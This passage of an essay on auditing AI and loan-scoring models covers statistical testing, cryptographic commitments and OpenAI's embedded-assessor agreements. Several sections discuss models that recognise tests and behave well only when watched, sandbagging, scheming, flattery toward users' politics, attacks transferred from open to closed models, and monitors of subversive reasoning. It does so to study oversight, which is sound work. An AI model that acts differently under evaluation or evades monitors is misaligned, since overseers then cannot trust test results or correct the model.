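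The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent. If she runs one applicant's file 3,000 times under different names, she learns mostly about that file. The tested applications must also resemble those the agent will handle, and the agent must behave the same way in tests as it does in actual use.

### Unfamiliar conditions and recognised tests

OpenAI described a failure of the second assumption in July 2026. It had built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI noticed this through monitoring, without needing an explanation of the model. It then paused access and wrote new tests based on what it had seen. Tests designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss such behaviour, because a model that works for longer has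 more opportunities to go wrong.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about a model's behavior outside the settings tested. Careful testers therefore limit their conclusions. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, reports finding no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models used for comparison. That could be true even if all the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were risky.

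The third assumption fails if a system can recognise a test. Volkswagen had to program its engine software to defeat emissions tests, but a language model can come to recognise a test without anyone programming it to. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. If an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, even 3 million clean runs are no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work.

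An auditor can reduce this problem by examining decisions the agent made in normal use, but then she can examine only cases that have already arisen. The problem hardly affects a scoring model that receives only an income, a payment record and a number of years, because test files look like any others. The exception is a model with a deliberately hidden alteration.

Some of the 2026 evidence is more encouraging. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, still counts test results among the industry's best evidence about safety.

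### Krishnan's case against interpretability

In *Against Interpretability*, summarised by Pedeferri (2021), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people put too much weight on interpretability. She objects that "interpretability" and related terms have no clear meaning. She also argues that people usually want interpretability for some other purpose, such as detecting discrimination or judging whether a decision was justified, and that they can often achieve that purpose in other ways.

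The table of approvals by income supports her view. The auditor wanted to know whether the bank disadvantaged one group, and counting approvals answered much of that question more directly than explaining the model's weights would have.

But an auditor can only run tests she has thought of. In the newsgroup model that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, nobody would have thought to test the word "Posting" before LIME listed it. An explanation can suggest what to test even if it is too unreliable to serve as evidence, and the test can then confirm or refute the suspicion. This supports the weak form of the claim, that explanations make audits better. Krishnan's argument also works less well for a refused applicant, who in many cases has a legal right to reasons, because approval rates for other people don't explain why she was refused.

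### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Kroll and colleagues show how an auditor could check a decision without seeing the model. Their goal is procedural regularity, which means that a decision-maker applied the same procedure to everyone and did not design it to disadvantage a particular person. The decision-maker has to prove that it fixed the procedure before it knew who would apply, that it used this procedure in every case, and that anyone with the procedure and the inputs could reproduce each result. If the procedure involves chance, nobody with an interest in the outcome may control the random numbers.

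Publishing the code would not prove all of this, because the bank might have run different code. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose cryptographic commitments, the short codes that can also tie an explanation to one set of weights. They work like sealed envelopes. In a simple version, the bank adds a long random number to its model file, runs a public formula on both and publishes the result.

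The random number is the opening key, which the bank reveals if it has to open the envelope. Without it, an outsider could easily uncover a short text such as "refused" by running the formula on "refused" and "approved" and seeing which result matched the commitment.

For a loan, the scheme has three steps:

1. Before it accepts applications, the bank publishes A, a commitment to its model, in a place that establishes the date, such as a newspaper.
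2. For each applicant, it publishes B, a commitment to her data, and C, a commitment to her result.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the model in A, run on the data in B, gives the result in C. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

An applicant who receives the keys to B and C can confirm that they contain her data and her 345 points. The auditor can verify the proofs for all applicants against the same A. If an engineer had deployed version 6 after the bank committed to version 7, the bank could not have produced the proof, unless both versions happened to give the same score. A court that wanted to know more could order the bank to open A.

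If a rule involves chance, the bank could generate every random choice from one recorded number, the seed, so that an auditor can replay the decision. To prevent the bank from trying seeds until it gets the result it wants, Kroll and colleagues suggest making the seed from a number the bank committed to in advance and one the applicant writes on her form.

A commitment alone doesn't stop the bank from sealing meaningless data or losing the key. If either happens, an authority could assume that the contents would have counted against the bank, as courts do when a party destroys evidence. The zero-knowledge proof avoids most of this problem, because the bank can't produce one for meaningless data. But the proofs can be inefficient for some applications, and a model with billions of weights needs far more computation than a lottery, one of the article's main examples.

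The scheme proves that the bank followed its rule, but the rule itself could be bad. A model that took 100 points from everyone in one district would pass. Kroll and colleagues say that the bank could also prove specific properties, for instance that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender were reversed. Someone has to choose those properties, and the gender test would miss other data that act as stand-ins for gender. The proof also doesn't check whether the data the bank committed to are accurate, so it would miss a clerk's typing errors.

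Within those limits, the scheme is a clear counterexample to the strong claim. An auditor can verify that the bank applied one fixed rule to all applicants, even if nobody has explained the model and she has never seen it.

### The argument for deeper access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn against relying on outputs alone. They point out that companies have an interest in limiting what auditors see. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input and output tests. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated.

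Their basic objection is that a model has too many possible inputs to test them all, and that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the untested inputs without further assumptions. The bound of 1 in 1,000 depends on such assumptions. It describes an average over ordinary applications and does not cover an input that somebody designed to make the model fail.

White-box access makes such inputs easier to find. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest towards a failure, instead of guessing. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities return after the developer has suppressed them.

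Another of their examples is flattery, in which a language model adapts its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who sees only the outputs can show that a model doesn't do this only by collecting examples. It would be stronger evidence if a program couldn't tell from the model's internal signals whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. A bank could run the same test for an applicant's district, though the program may fail to detect the district only because it is too weak.

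They also want auditors to have access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results, which they call outside-the-box access. An auditor who knows that the bank trained its model only on loans from cities would know to test the model on rural applicants. This access doesn't require progress in interpreting models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also accepts that some audits need more than black-box access, but treats it as the minimum. Black-box tests give concrete evidence about the system being audited, work on any type of model, and are easy to repeat. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but that guarantee doesn't hold for a model that recognises when it is being tested.

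Later evidence has weakened one part of the case for white-box access, since AuditBench found that tools for reading a model's internals helped an automated investigator less than good black-box tools did. Incidents in 2026 strengthened another part by making access to the development process look more important. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use.

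### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide audits of AI companies into four levels according to how much an auditor has to take on trust:

| Level and length | Typical access | Could catch | Would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited: weeks to a few months | Outputs and written reasoning of several versions; company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
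| 2. Moderate: months | Some internal signals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High: several years | All models' weights; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
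| 4. Very high: continuous | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost figures as very uncertain. They recommend the first level as a baseline for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

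A level-two auditor could conclude that she had reproduced the company's internal tests and that staff had followed the approval procedure for a release. Neither conclusion requires explaining any output. Reading a model's internals first appears at the second level, as a way to investigate sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming in a test). It becomes "comprehensive" at the third level, but is still one method alongside monitoring, interviews and accounts of computer use.

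Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote such audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI's funders include employees of leading AI companies and a company that works on AI insurance.

Actual tests are often shorter than even the first level's few weeks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of testing before the release of GPT-6 Astra but got four. According to a voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

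### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 16 November the company published OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | Subject | What it may see | Main limits |
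|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training versions, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Four months; approved staff only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of what it did in training and tests, monitoring records | One run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
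| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not defined further | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's team of six may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

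Critics say the assessors don't have the access an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem allowed to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff message each other. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

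The choice of subjects may matter more to an auditor than Slack does. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check would be a process audit, the kind that depends least on understanding the model. The agreements resemble the second level of assurance in length and technical access, but that level also includes decision records and interviews across several departments.

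Anthropic made a different choice in September, when it gave embedded evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture employee-like access. Deeper access doesn't make an auditor independent, however, and NPR notes that Accenture has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools.

### Secrecy, skill or opacity

Most of the complaints about the November agreements concern secrecy, one of Burrell's three causes of opacity. OpenAI could give the assessors access to Slack, let them interview anyone and widen METR's scope without any scientific advance. A vendor that won't let a bank's auditor run its scoring model creates the same obstacle, which a contract or a law could remove.

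A shortage of skilled people and time also hinders auditing. The chief executive of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. People with the necessary expertise have often worked with the companies they would assess, which makes independence harder. Money, training and longer test periods would help with much of this, but less where no method exists to teach. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, said that he lacked "good approaches" for understanding the actions and aims of AI agents when many of them work together, according to Mother Jones.

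Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) shows where opacity begins, in the strict sense of the mismatch Burrell describes. It lists four claims a developer should be able to make confidently: training did not encourage its model to subvert the developer's controls, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never attempted it in internal use, and monitors would detect any reasoning about it.

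With complete logs and enough people to read them, auditors could largely check the claim about internal use. The training records show which behaviour was rewarded, but not what the model learned from the rewards. A test that finds no problems is weak evidence unless the assessors know whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Monitors can detect subversive reasoning only if it appears in the text or in internal signals that someone knows how to read.
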